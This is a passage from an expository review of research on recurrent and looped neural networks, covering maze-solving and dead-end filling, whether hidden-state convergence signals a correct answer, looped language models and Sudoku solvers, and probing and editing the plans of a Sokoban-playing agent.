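The first round fills D and F, which are dead ends because D connects only to G and F only to C. G and C then have one open neighbour each, so the second round fills them. The only dead ends left are the start and the goal, and the remaining squares, A, B, E, H and I, form the path.

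This procedure suits a convolutional network that runs for many ticks, because updating a square requires checking only its neighbours, all squares can be updated at once, and the rule is the same in every round. The number of rounds needed depends on the longest side branch, so larger mazes generally need more, but further rounds change nothing once the path is clear.

Suppose we now open the wall between E and F. The squares B, C, F and E then form a loop, so each has at least two open neighbours. Dead-end filling still removes D and G, but it never removes C and F, however many rounds it runs, so its output contains a detour that is not part of the shortest path.

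### Have the networks learned an algorithm?

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues took a maze network that Bansal and colleagues had trained with both remedies and tested it on mazes that differed from its training data in ways other than size. When only size differed, the network solved all 100 test mazes of 99×99 pixels after 3,000 ticks, although it had trained only on 9×9 mazes.

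The start was a dead end in every training maze. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72. These mazes were no larger than the training mazes, and extra ticks did not restore accuracy. The network failed more often when the start had more open neighbours. Its mistakes were often in the start square or right next to it, where the training mazes had never required a choice between corridors.

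Knutson and colleagues added loops to the mazes by removing walls at random, and the network's accuracy fell rapidly as loops became more common. Running it for more than 30 ticks made no difference. When the network was wrong, it tended to leave the loops in its output, as dead-end filling does.

They then compared the network with a dead-end-filling program on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The two gave the same answer, whether right or wrong, on 98.8% of the mazes.

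Matches on mazes with loops are stronger evidence that the network uses dead-end filling. On a maze without loops, any correct solver gives the same output as dead-end filling, so a match there is little evidence of the method used. Dead-end filling gets loops wrong in a specific way, such as by keeping the detour through C and F in the example above. A network that searched for the shortest path would leave out that detour, and one that made random errors would rarely reproduce it exactly.

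Even so, the network does not carry out dead-end filling exactly. If the start in the example moves from A to B, which has three neighbours, dead-end filling still works. It fills A, D and F, then C and G, and leaves the path from B to I. But the network fails on more than a quarter of 9×9 mazes when the start can have several neighbours. Knutson and colleagues conclude that it has learned dead-end filling approximately. Their comparison also covers only the final outputs, and two procedures can reach the same output by different steps. They cite some earlier evidence that the intermediate steps also match.

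An equilibrium network that Anil and colleagues had trained on the same mazes had different strengths. It became less reliable on mazes larger than 59×59, but its accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell only to 0.94 when the start had several neighbours. Ranking the two networks by maze size alone would therefore be misleading. The equilibrium network's outputs seldom matched those of dead-end filling exactly, but they often looked similar, with parts of the path missing.

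### What more varied training data changed

To address these failures, Knutson and colleagues added loops to the training data by removing each remaining wall in the 9×9 mazes with probability p, and trained new networks on the result. Even a p of 0.01 greatly improved overall accuracy across test mazes with different sizes and numbers of loops, especially for the recurrent network. At that probability, about 15% of the training mazes should contain at least one loop, because a loop-free 9×9 maze has 16 walls that could open and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁶.

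The same change made the networks worse at generalizing to larger mazes. The recurrent network trained on mazes without loops solved the larger loop-free mazes perfectly, while networks trained on mazes with more loops lost accuracy as the mazes grew. Their answers also no longer consistently matched those of dead-end filling, and Knutson and colleagues could not identify another procedure that matched them.

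One possible reason is that loops make the task itself harder to extend to larger mazes. Dead-end filling only requires each square to count its open neighbours, which is equally easy in a maze of any size. A network has to compare two distances to choose the shorter way round a loop, and in a large maze these can be far longer than any in its training mazes. A rule that compares distances correctly in 9×9 mazes could therefore fail in larger ones.

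The recurrent network and a new equilibrium network reached nearly the same overall accuracy when they trained on the same data, despite their different designs and training methods. In these experiments, the variety of the training mazes mattered more than the choice of network.

### Why larger mazes cannot identify the procedure

Dead-end filling and shortest-path search give the same answer on every loop-free maze, whether it is 9×9 or 801×801. The original training and test mazes had no loops, so the training data did not favor either procedure. Finding out which one the network learned requires a maze on which the two give different answers, so testing on even larger loop-free mazes could not have revealed it.

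The tests on larger mazes rule out the possibility that the network merely memorised 9×9 mazes or learned a fixed routine of 30 ticks, since neither would let it solve 99×99 mazes by running for 3,000 ticks. The extra ticks must repeat something that remains useful far beyond the training problems, which is good evidence of a reusable procedure. However, the procedure may be correct only for mazes that share some feature of the training data, such as a start with one neighbour.

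A high score also does not show that a network follows the corridors. Etcheverry and colleagues compared their network with a small recurrent one that can connect any two parts of a maze directly. The second network needed fewer ticks and did not seem to follow a path step by step.

*2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trained a network on 30×30 mazes from one generator and tested it on 1,000 mazes of the same size from another, which had different corridor shapes and wall density. The network found a valid path in all of them and the shortest path in 99.4%.

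## Measurements of the hidden state: does settling mean that the problem is solved?

The best maze networks can run for thousands more ticks than they did in training without losing the answer. One plausible explanation is that their states settle. According to Knutson and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues observed that a properly trained network approached a fixed point even on problems larger than those in training, and suggested that this was why it succeeded. On that view, a state that changes less with each tick is a sign that the network is approaching a solution.

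The idea would explain several findings. If the right answer is at a fixed point that attracts the state from everywhere, extra ticks can do no harm, and a larger problem only needs more of them. This would also explain why a network recovered after its state was swapped for one from another maze. Anil and colleagues compare such a network to gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function, which reaches the bottom from any start and needs more steps when the bowl is badly stretched. By contrast, running a weather simulation for longer does not improve its forecast for a given day.

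### A score for path independence

Anil and colleagues proposed that, among networks that do well on their training problems, the path-independent ones make better use of extra ticks. To test this they defined an *asymptotic alignment score*. With two mazes, A and B, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the network on each maze from a blank state for many ticks, and keep the two final states.
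2. Run it on maze A again, but start from the final state for maze B, and do the reverse for maze B.
3. For each maze, take the cosine of the angle between the old and new final states, and average the results.

A score of 1 means that the final states point in the same direction whatever state the network started from. The cosine does not depend on the length of the states, so scores are comparable across networks whose activations differ in scale.

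Final states from other mazes might be unusually easy starting points, so the researchers also used an optimiser to search for the worst ones. A maze network with a score of 1.00 still solved every 13×13 maze from the starts the optimiser found. Another network, with a score of 0.32, solved 87% of the mazes from its usual start but none from the optimiser's starts.

For the main comparison, Anil and colleagues trained groups of 12 prefix-sum networks that differed in learning rate, number of ticks during training and whether they rescaled their weights. They tested the networks on strings of 16 to 256 bits, with up to 512 solver steps. Networks with higher scores were more accurate, and the same was true of maze networks. Low-scoring networks got worse with extra ticks, even on problems the same size as those in training.

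Good training might produce both high scores and high accuracy without one causing the other. To test this, the researchers retrained 12 of the prefix-sum networks in three ways. In one version, half the training examples started from random noise instead of a blank state. In another, the number of ticks varied at random. Both changes raised the score and the accuracy. The third version added a penalty for reaching similar final states from different starts, which lowered both.

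These interventions are the best evidence for the convergence view, but each changes more than path independence. Random starts and random run lengths also train a network to continue from varied states, as progressive training does. The penalty competes with the main training objective and might reduce accuracy for that reason alone.

The score can also be misleading, because a network that ignored its input and always ended in the same state would score a perfect 1. The hypothesis therefore covers only networks that already solve their training problems.

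### A correct solver that keeps alternating

To see where the states go, Knutson and colleagues ran the recurrent maze solver of Bansal and colleagues and an equilibrium network from Anil and colleagues on 100 loop-free mazes of each size. They ignored the first 3,000 iterations, by which time any gradual approach should be over, and recorded the states from iteration 3,001 to 3,400.

If the step change stays constant above zero, the state may be drifting steadily or jumping back and forth between two places. To tell these cases apart, the researchers used *topological data analysis*, which describes the shape of a set of points by counting its clusters and loops.

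The method treats the 400 states as points and draws a small ball around each. As the balls grow, neighbouring ones merge into clusters, and a ring of merged balls encloses a hole. If the state has settled, all the points lie in practically the same place and form one cluster with no hole. A state that alternates between two values gives two clusters, which stay separate until the balls are large enough to bridge the gap. A state that travels around a ring gives one cluster with a hole. The method counts only clusters and holes that last over a wide range of ball sizes, so a little scatter doesn't affect the result.

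The recurrent solver hardly ever settled on a point:

| Maze size | One point | Two alternating points | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9×9** | 15 | 79 | 6 |
| **19×19** | 0 | 88 | 12 |
| **29×29** | 0 | 95 | 5 |
| **39×39** | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| **49×49** | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| **59×59** | 0 | 98 | 2 |

The other patterns included single rings and pairs of rings, with the state jumping between the two rings in a pair. The solver still had perfect accuracy on mazes of all these sizes. The equilibrium network reached a fixed point on every maze, including all the 69×69-pixel ones, but got some of the largest mazes wrong.

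Knutson and colleagues report no correlation between the type of long-run behaviour and accuracy. Neither network could have shown one by itself, since the recurrent network made no mistakes and the equilibrium network always settled. The recurrent network reaches its final state by repeating its update, while the equilibrium network uses Broyden's method, which searches for a fixed point. Some of the equilibrium network's settling and some of its errors are therefore due to Broyden's method. With a tighter limit on how much the method could store about its earlier steps, the equilibrium network failed on every 49×49 maze.

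These reservations don't affect the two counterexamples. One network gave right answers without settling, and another settled on wrong ones.

In the earlier two-part example, the answer did not depend on the moving part of the state. An answer that does depend on the moving part can also stay fixed, because the output layers turn many different states into the same picture. Each pixel's label depends only on whether "path" or "not path" scores higher. Suppose a pixel is labeled "path" whenever a particular number in the state is positive. If that number alternates between 2.9 and 3.1, the picture never changes. Training rewards the right picture, which both states produce, so it does not favor either one.

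### How much movement counts

Anil and colleagues had already seen limit cycles with correct answers and measured the size of these cycles. In one maze network, the distance between successive states in a cycle averaged 0.9% of the length of the state vector on 9×9 mazes, 0.49% on 13×13 mazes and 1.5% on 25×25 mazes. At these averages, a program that stops when the change falls below 2% would stop on all three maze sizes, while one with a 0.1% threshold would run forever.

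If a network settles into a tiny two-point cycle, which of the two points it is at can still hold one bit of information about its start. An alignment score of 0.99 cannot distinguish this from forgetting the start completely, because two states of equal length that differ by 1% have a cosine of about 0.99995.

In these networks, step changes that stayed large were a better warning sign of failure. Anil and colleagues examined individual bit strings and found three groups. On some strings the network settled, with high alignment and nearly always a correct answer. On others it entered a cycle in which step changes stayed small without vanishing, and alignment and accuracy remained high. On the rest it diverged, with large step changes, low alignment and mostly wrong answers.

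### Layers and tokens that settle separately

A looped transformer has several layers inside its loop, so its "state" could mean the output of any of them. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that if the whole loop reaches a fixed point, every layer in it reaches one too, and these points can differ. Suppose the first layer computes 0.5s + 4 and the second subtracts 2. Starting at 4, the first layer gives 6 and the second returns it to 4. Someone who records every layer sees 4, 6, 4, 6, even though the state after each complete pass is always 4. The maze solver's alternation is different, because its state changed from one complete tick to the next.

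Blayney and colleagues tested four language models on 256 school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K. At each pass, they measured how far every layer's state was from its value after 128 passes. In Huginn-0125, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to looping, each layer's state quickly settled at its own point. The fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting.

Ouro's step changes nevertheless became small, much as in the earlier theoretical example, where the state keeps slowing down but never stops. A rule based only on the latest step change could wrongly classify Ouro as settled. Comparing each state with a much later one, here the state at pass 128, avoids this mistake, but only for passes well before 128, because the distance must reach zero at pass 128 itself.

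Geiping and colleagues had noticed that the states of some tokens (words or parts of words) in Huginn orbit or slide instead of settling. Blayney and colleagues searched the whole GSM8K test set for such tokens and found that they made up about 0.02% of the total, or 0.14% when a long description of the assistant's character preceded the question. They counted a token as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the last state on at least 90% of passes. Cycles as small as those in the maze network of Anil and colleagues would also have counted as settled, so the rarity of large orbits in language models does not contradict the maze results.

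Tokens also settle at different times. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, trained a model of 57 million parameters with a random number of passes, eight on average. After each pass, Logan compared the model's predictions for the next token with those from the pass before, and counted a token as still changing if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them was above 0.001. The median token had settled by the sixth pass. At the eighth pass, 10% of tokens were still changing, and at the sixteenth, 0.1%. Spaces settled earliest on average and content words latest.

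Huang and colleagues found similar variety in Huginn using a criterion based on the state, which counted a token as settled once its step change stayed below 2% of the state's length. Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and the correlation between token position and settling time was only 0.14. The average step change for a whole text can therefore be small while some tokens are still changing.

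Logan matched the quality of eight passes with an average of 4.94 passes per token when each token stopped as soon as its predictions stabilised. When a small classifier, trained to judge from the current state whether a token needed more passes, decided when to stop, reaching the same quality took an average of 7.99. Both figures come from a single training run. They suggest that checking whether predictions have stabilised can be more reliable than using a classifier to predict whether more passes are needed.

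### Capable models without fixed points

Whether a language model settles depends heavily on how it was trained. Huang and colleagues trained looped models to run for exactly five passes. Running the models for 64 passes raised perplexity by more than 25% when training had backpropagated errors through all five passes, but by at most 2% when it had backpropagated them through only the last two.

The same paper used a practical test of settling. When a looped transformer processes a token, it uses stored information about earlier tokens, and it normally keeps a separate copy of this information for each pass. If the states have settled, the copies should be nearly the same, so the last one can replace the others.

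A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained at a fixed depth with backpropagation through every pass, scored 50.6% on GSM8K with all its copies and 21.2% with only the last one. The copies weren't interchangeable, yet the model worked well in normal use. It runs a computation of fixed length, as an ordinary deep network does, and its hidden state doesn't have to settle by the end.

### Settling without a useful answer

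An untrained network has learned nothing, so any settling must come from its design. Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer loops with random weights, using the layer arrangements found in Huginn, Ouro and the converted models. Most approached stable fixed points with input injection, but none did without it. Ouro's arrangement was unstable either way.

The changes between steps shrink partly because of how the input is injected. Input injection often joins the old state to the input and multiplies both by a matrix. With the usual random starting weights, the part of this matrix that acts on the old state has eigenvalues smaller than 1 in size, so it tends to shrink whatever the state contained. In the converted Llama model, the largest eigenvalue of this part was still only 0.48 after training. In designs like these, step changes should shrink whether or not the network has learned to solve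 anything.

One untrained design without injection only appeared to settle. Its state grew without limit, so each update became small relative to the state, and the cosine between successive states approached 1. The alignment score also relies on the cosine, so it is safer to report the length of the state with the score.

Trained networks can also settle on useless states. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers by applying one block four times. They compared twelve versions that differed in where and how the block normalised (rescaled) its activations.

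The position of the normalisation affected the results, while its type had little effect. When the block normalised the whole state after each update, the state stayed bounded and approached an attractor, but accuracy held for only a few passes beyond the four used in training. When it normalised only inside the update, accuracy held for longer, but the state grew and accuracy eventually collapsed. Adding an extra layer after the loop made the bounded models' final states cluster more tightly but didn't improve their answers.

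In the bounded models, the correct sum was available around the fourth pass but was lost once the state settled. The answer therefore had to be read before then.

Yang and colleagues still saw value in stability. They fine-tuned Ouro with a random number of passes and a penalty on the size of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue. After eight passes, the ordinary model's performance on GSM8K was 20.47% below its peak, and the stabilised model's was 8.26% below. The stabilised model's peak was also 4.01% higher.

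Blayney and colleagues isolated the effect of stability more cleanly. In versions of Parcae with 140 million parameters, they fixed the factor by which each pass multiplies the old state before adding anything new. With a factor of 0.25, prediction quality held steady well beyond the training range of 16 passes. With a factor of 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond that range. Both experiments suggest that settling keeps extra passes from making a good answer worse, but getting a good answer in the first place still depends on the training objective.

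### Puzzle solvers that stop when they settle

Some recent models are trained to settle on correct solutions. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* compares two of them on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of difficult 9×9 puzzles. Equilibrium Reasoners (EqR) learn attractors that are meant to be valid solutions, and are run from several starting states to find them. The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) stops when its state has nearly stopped changing. A numerical search found a fixed point that decodes to the correct solution for 86.1% of the puzzles with EqR and 90.4% with FPRM.

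The paper also introduces the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), which ignores one kind of movement on purpose. It treats the state at each position of the puzzle as a set of arrows in a plane. Turning all the arrows at one position by the same angle cannot change the answer, and the stopping rule disregards such turns. Two altered versions of QRR help to show how much the meaning of settling can vary:

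| Model | Puzzles solved | Runs that met the stopping rule | Wrong answers among those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FPRM** | 91.1% | 100% | 8.9% |
| **QRR** | 97.9% | 98.0% | 0.1% |
| **QRR, one shared angle for all positions** | 91.3% | 0% | – |
| **FPRM's block with QRR's momentum** | 77.0% | 100% | 23.0% |

(Momentum here means that each update continues partly in the direction of the one before.)

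FPRM met its stopping rule on every puzzle and solved 91.1% of them, so stopping could not be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With QRR, practically all the correct answers came from runs that stopped, since 99.9% of 98.0% is 97.9%. QRR therefore failed on nearly all the puzzles for which its hidden state was still changing after 35,000 steps. The version with one shared angle solved about as many puzzles as FPRM but never met the stopping rule.

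Settling was thus an almost perfect test of correctness in one model and worthless in another on the same puzzles. Researchers need to measure its reliability for each model and stopping rule, using problems with known answers.

### Oscillations that delay settling

Near a solution, FPRM's slowest movement is usually an alternation, and that of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), an older puzzle solver, is a slow spiral. Such a movement can hold back the rest of the state. Let

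u′ = −0.9u

e′ = 0.5e + u

where u is the oscillating part and e is the rest. On its own, e would halve at every tick and fall from 1 to about a millionth in 20 ticks. If u also starts at 1, e is still about 0.09 in size after 20 ticks, because u keeps pushing it. In the long run, e shrinks by only 10% per tick, the rate of the slower part.

*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* tested this in the trained networks by removing the oscillating part once, close to a solution, then letting the network run as usual. The rest of the state settled sooner, by about as much as the linear theory predicted, and the answer stayed the same. Without the oscillation's contribution, FPRM's median settling time fell from 218 to 162 layer applications, so the oscillation accounted for about a quarter of the time the network seemed to spend finishing the puzzle.

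However, another experiment suggests that oscillation can help early in a run, though not later. The alternating part of every update was halved from a chosen moment onwards. When the halving began before the answer had stabilised, final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points, although this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.6 to 13.1). Removing a comparable amount of movement in a direction that did not oscillate lowered it by 1.1 points, an effect that could not be distinguished from zero. When the halving began after the answer had stabilised, nothing changed.

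### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A network can solve a problem without converging to a fixed point. The maze solver alternated between two states and was right every time. The language model trained at a fixed depth had no fixed point, and the QRR version with a shared angle solved 91.3% of its puzzles without ever meeting its stopping rule.

Under a weaker version of the convergence view, the state only has to stay within the region that decodes to one answer. Knutson and colleagues agree that a solver which remains correct must end up in such a region, but this only restates that its answer no longer changes. If we read a network's answer at a fixed tick, its state doesn't have to stay in such a region, as the addition models show.

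Convergence is not sufficient for a correct answer either. The equilibrium network settled on wrong paths, FPRM on wrong grids and the addition models on wrong sums, while loops with random weights settled without learning any task. Settling also doesn't show how much computation took place, since an update that ignores its old state settles after one tick.

The claim by Anil and colleagues still holds, because it compares whole networks and doesn't require fixed points. Among networks that fit their training data, those whose eventual behavior doesn't depend on their starting state tend to improve more with extra ticks. This is a good reason to train for path independence, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular run has found the answer, especially in a network that nearly always settles.

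### Better evidence

If settling reflects work on the problem, harder problems should take longer. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* tested this on 42,023 Sudoku boards. The rank correlation between stopping time and the number of blank squares was 0.36 for QRR and 0.20 for FPRM. The correlations were almost the same when difficulty was measured by how often a conventional solver had to backtrack. They are modest, but they can't be the result of information having further to travel in larger problems, because all the boards are the same size.

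Settling time also seems to depend largely on the number of passes used in training. In Logan's experiments, prediction quality stopped improving after about four passes in a model trained with four on average, and after about eight in a model trained with eight, though the two models also differed in size and training text. Settling times for easy and hard problems should therefore be compared within one model. It also helps to know which problems the model solved, because the Looped Actor's number of passes rose with difficulty only on boards it went on to solve.

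An untrained network of the same design provides a baseline. If the changes in its hidden state from step to step shrink as fast as the trained network's, the shrinking comes from the architecture. If its settling time also rises with the number of blank squares, a correlation between settling time and difficulty may reflect the format of the input. The untrained network should not reach a final state from which one can read the solution.

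Perturbing the hidden state or restarting it from different values tests what its movement does. If a network reaches the same state from many starts and that state decodes to the right answer, the network must have obtained the answer from the input. In the state-swapping experiment of Bansal and colleagues, recovery took longer than solving the maze from a normal start, which suggests that the network worked out the solution again. The effect of a disturbance also depends on its timing, as halving FPRM's oscillation showed.

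The most direct method is to decode the answer at every tick and track it separately from the state. One equilibrium network that Anil and colleagues trained was still far from a fixed point after up to 40 solver steps on 9×9 mazes. The mismatch between its state and the next update was 11.83, compared with 0.016 after up to 400 steps on 25×25 mazes. It still solved 99.96% of the smaller mazes, so its answers were almost always correct even though its state was far from settled.

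A stable answer may still be wrong. In Sudoku, a program could easily catch the wrong grids on which FPRM stopped by checking whether each completed grid keeps the given numbers and obeys the rules.

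## Observation of agents: what extra ticks do to a plan

A maze network outputs its whole answer, so researchers can read it at every tick, but a Sokoban agent outputs only its next move and an estimate of future reward. To see what extra ticks change, researchers first counted how many more levels the agent solved, and later learned to read its plan from the hidden state.

### Thinking before the first move

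Guez and colleagues gave trained agents up to ten thinking steps at the start of each episode. For a DRC(3,3), that means up to 30 extra ticks on one unchanging board. On 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, success rose by about 5%. An agent with a simpler LSTM, whose state is a list of numbers rather than a grid, did not improve.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and found that six thinking steps raised success on medium levels by 4.7%. Beyond 16 steps, success declined slightly.

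The extra steps seem to help mainly by preventing early mistakes. In levels that the agent solved only when given six thinking steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Placing a box earns a point at once, but the box may then block another. Levels with longer solutions also tended to need more thinking steps.

Thinking steps help on some levels and hurt on others, which the averages don't show. In one case, they made the agent take an unnecessary detour, though it still solved the level. Among levels from public collections, the agent solved one with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, and it needed 128 to solve another.

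Bush and colleagues designed levels in which the agent must consider something far away. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target seals the corridor, so the agent has to push it aside. The agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps to solve at least half the levels with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, respectively.

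Every four extra squares of corridor thus required about three more ticks. This pattern fits a computation that moves along the corridor. A general benefit of extra ticks, such as giving the state time to move away from its initial zeros, would not depend on the corridor's length in this way.

### Reading the plan

At each square of the board, each layer of the agent's state holds a list of 32 numbers, g. For each possible label k, a linear probe multiplies these numbers by a list of weights, wₖ, and adds up the results to get the score wₖ · g. It then chooses the label with the highest score.

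Bush and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square, and another to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The labels were up, down, left, right and never. They obtained the correct labels by letting the agent finish the episode and recording what it did.

With five labels and 32 numbers, such a probe has only 160 weights, far too few to solve the puzzle on its own. For comparison, the researchers trained similar probes on the raw description of the board. They scored both with F1, which penalises missed and false predictions and equals 1 for a perfect probe. For box pushes, probes on the agent's middle layer scored above 0.91 for each of the four directions, while probes on the raw board never scored above 0.31.

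The agent appears to store its plan as a map of the board. Drawn as arrows, the decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Larger probes used to decode the plan as a sequence of moves, one for each of the next ten steps, did only modestly better than probes on the raw board.

To watch these maps develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes and decoded the plan after each of the 15 ticks. The average F1 rose over the ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded routes also became longer.

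F1 compares the plan with the agent's later actions, not with a correct solution, so an agent that became more committed to a bad route would also score higher. But commitment alone cannot explain why thinking steps help the agent solve more levels.

### Editing the plan

A probe can pick up information that the agent never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the plan and checked whether the agent's behavior changed accordingly. To make the state at a square look more like label k, they added that label's weights to it:

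new g = g + wₖ

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along either a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They added the probe weights for "never" along the short route and those for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with the weights of random, untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

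| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| **2** | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| **3** | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits to the agent's path succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates varied between probes with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. Some random edits may make the agent take the other route just by disrupting the short one. The box edits in the third layer are the most convincing, because random edits there almost never worked.

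Editing the agent's state can also have the same effect as extra ticks. On another 200 levels with a corridor that the agent must not block, it solved none without thinking steps and most with them. Bush and colleagues then removed the thinking steps and edited the agent's state to include a plan to step into the corridor or push the obstructing box aside. The agent solved levels that it had always failed. Adding the missing part of the plan was therefore enough to change the outcome, which is good evidence that thinking steps help by supplying that part.

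Edits were less reliable on ordinary hard levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found that an edit changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate was 82.5% when they tried all the other directions for a box and counted a success if any worked without an obvious deadlock.

### Pacing

The agent sometimes gets extra ticks by walking in a small circle back to where it started, without touching a box. It does this even though it loses 0.1 points per step in Taufeeque and colleagues' version of the game. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most began in the first five steps. Only the player's position changes during a cycle, so the agent spends these ticks on nearly the same board.

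On hard levels, the F1 of decoded plans rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points at comparable times outside them. This comparison is suggestive but not decisive, because plans were much worse when a cycle began (an F1 of 51%, against 68% for other steps) and so had more room to improve.

Replacing the cycles with thinking steps gives better evidence. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, the researchers stopped the agent just before it began a cycle and gave it as many thinking steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then acted as it would have after the cycle for at least 30 steps.

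They also trained new agents that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agents stood still, but the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed about the same. Training seems to reward the delay, whether or not the agent moves during it.

That doesn't mean the agent represents that it is stalling. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The agent may just pace when no part of the plan is strong enough to determine a useful move.

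### How the network extends a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without a probe. The DRC(3,3) has 96 *channels*, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. They classified 59 of the channels as *path channels*. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Setting the box channels by hand changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of tests.

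Some path channels represent roughly the next ten moves, and others represent moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The agent can therefore hold two plans for one square. If it has to push one box right across the square and later push another down across it, a long-term channel stores the second push until the agent has made the first.

The network builds the paths with convolution *kernels*, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the values around it. First, kernels that take the board as input mark squares at or near the boxes and targets. Other kernels then extend these marks. In a "box right" channel, a forward kernel copies a mark one square to the right, because a box pushed right ends up there and may need another push. A backward kernel copies a mark one square to the left, because a box moving right must have come from there. Paths therefore grow from boxes and targets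 at the same time.

These one-square shifts encode part of the rules of movement, although the agent was never given a model of the game. Weaker kernels produce turns by copying marks between channels for different directions. Because these kernels are weaker, a path tends to continue straight until something stops it.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The extension kernels copy both positive and negative values, so a path that runs into a wall can disappear, starting from the blocked end. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on 512 levels. They selected squares where a mark was about to lose more than half its strength next to a negative value, and made that value positive. The mark then survived in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative values also serving other functions in short-term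 channels, such as competition between directions.

In that competition, short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest. The researchers showed this on a level with two equally good routes. When they set the kernels between "box down" and "box right" to zero, both routes remained active.

They found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts, and competition in most of them. The account is incomplete, since 21 of the channels have no clear interpretation and the mechanism does not explain how the agent decides when to switch boxes.

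### A corridor, tick by tick

In this example, lines connect squares that a box can move between, and walls surround everything else. The box starts on A and the target is F. The player can reach the squares to the left of A and above it, so it can push the box right or down.

```
A --- B --- C
|
D
|
E
|
F
```

Suppose that each tick extends a path by one square, and that a path blocked by a wall loses one square per tick from its blocked end. Leaving out competition for now, the marks develop as follows:

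| Tick | Squares marked "push right" | Squares marked "push down" |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | A | A, E |
| **2** | A, B | A, D, E |
| **3** | A, B, C | A, D, E |
| **4** | A, B | A, D, E |
| **5** | A | A, D, E |
| **6** | none | A, D, E |
| **7** | none | A, D, E |

At tick 1, the network marks both possible pushes at the box and the final push onto the target. The downward path is complete at tick 2, when the part growing from the box meets the part growing from the target. Meanwhile, the other path grows toward C, where another push would drive the box into a wall. From tick 4, this path shrinks back from its tip, much as dead-end filling removes a side branch of a maze. Nothing changes at tick 7.

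A DRC(3,3) chooses its first move after tick 3, when both pushes at A still have marks. If the agent pushes right, the box enters a dead end one square wide, where the player can't get behind it to push it back. One thinking step adds ticks 4 to 6, which remove the wrong option.

The assumed speed is about right for the trained network. On one 20×20 level, its paths extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target within four environment steps, or 12 ticks.

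Competition can settle the choice at A sooner. Let d be the strength of "push down" at A and r the strength of "push right", with the updates

d′ = 1.5d − r

r′ = 1.5r − d

and set any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. If d starts at 0.5 and r at 0.4, they become 0.35 and 0.1 after one tick, and 0.425 and 0 after two. By the fifth tick, d has reached 1 and r is still 0. A small early lead has become a firm choice. In one level with two equally good routes, both were visible in the trained network at the second tick, and the choice at the box's square was made by the sixth.

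If the dead end led early, it would win at first, and the agent would depend on pruning to correct the mistake. Taufeeque and colleagues observed such a correction on the same 20×20 level. A path growing back from the target went straight past the correct turning and ran into a wall. Negative values then spread back along it, the alternative turning became active, and the agent had found a correct route by step 28. When the researchers made the negative values near the wall positive, the plan went through the wall instead.

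### Why more ticks fail on larger boards

The kernels apply to a board of any size, but the DRC's final layers fit only the 10×10 boards used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced these layers with small probes that read the next move from the state. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10×10 in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 levels no larger than the training boards. Some of the levels it solved had three to four times the area of a training board.

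They also built levels in which the agent has to push boxes through long, parallel lanes joined in a zig-zag. The agent solved these levels at every size up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 onwards, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

The reason may be that, on large boards, activation in the path channels fades as a path gets longer. On one 40×40 level, the plan could not extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Suppose each new square receives 0.8 times the strength of the one before, and a strength below 0.1 has no effect. A path that starts with strength 1 stops after ten more squares. Further ticks don't extend it, so the plan has reached a fixed point without reaching the target.

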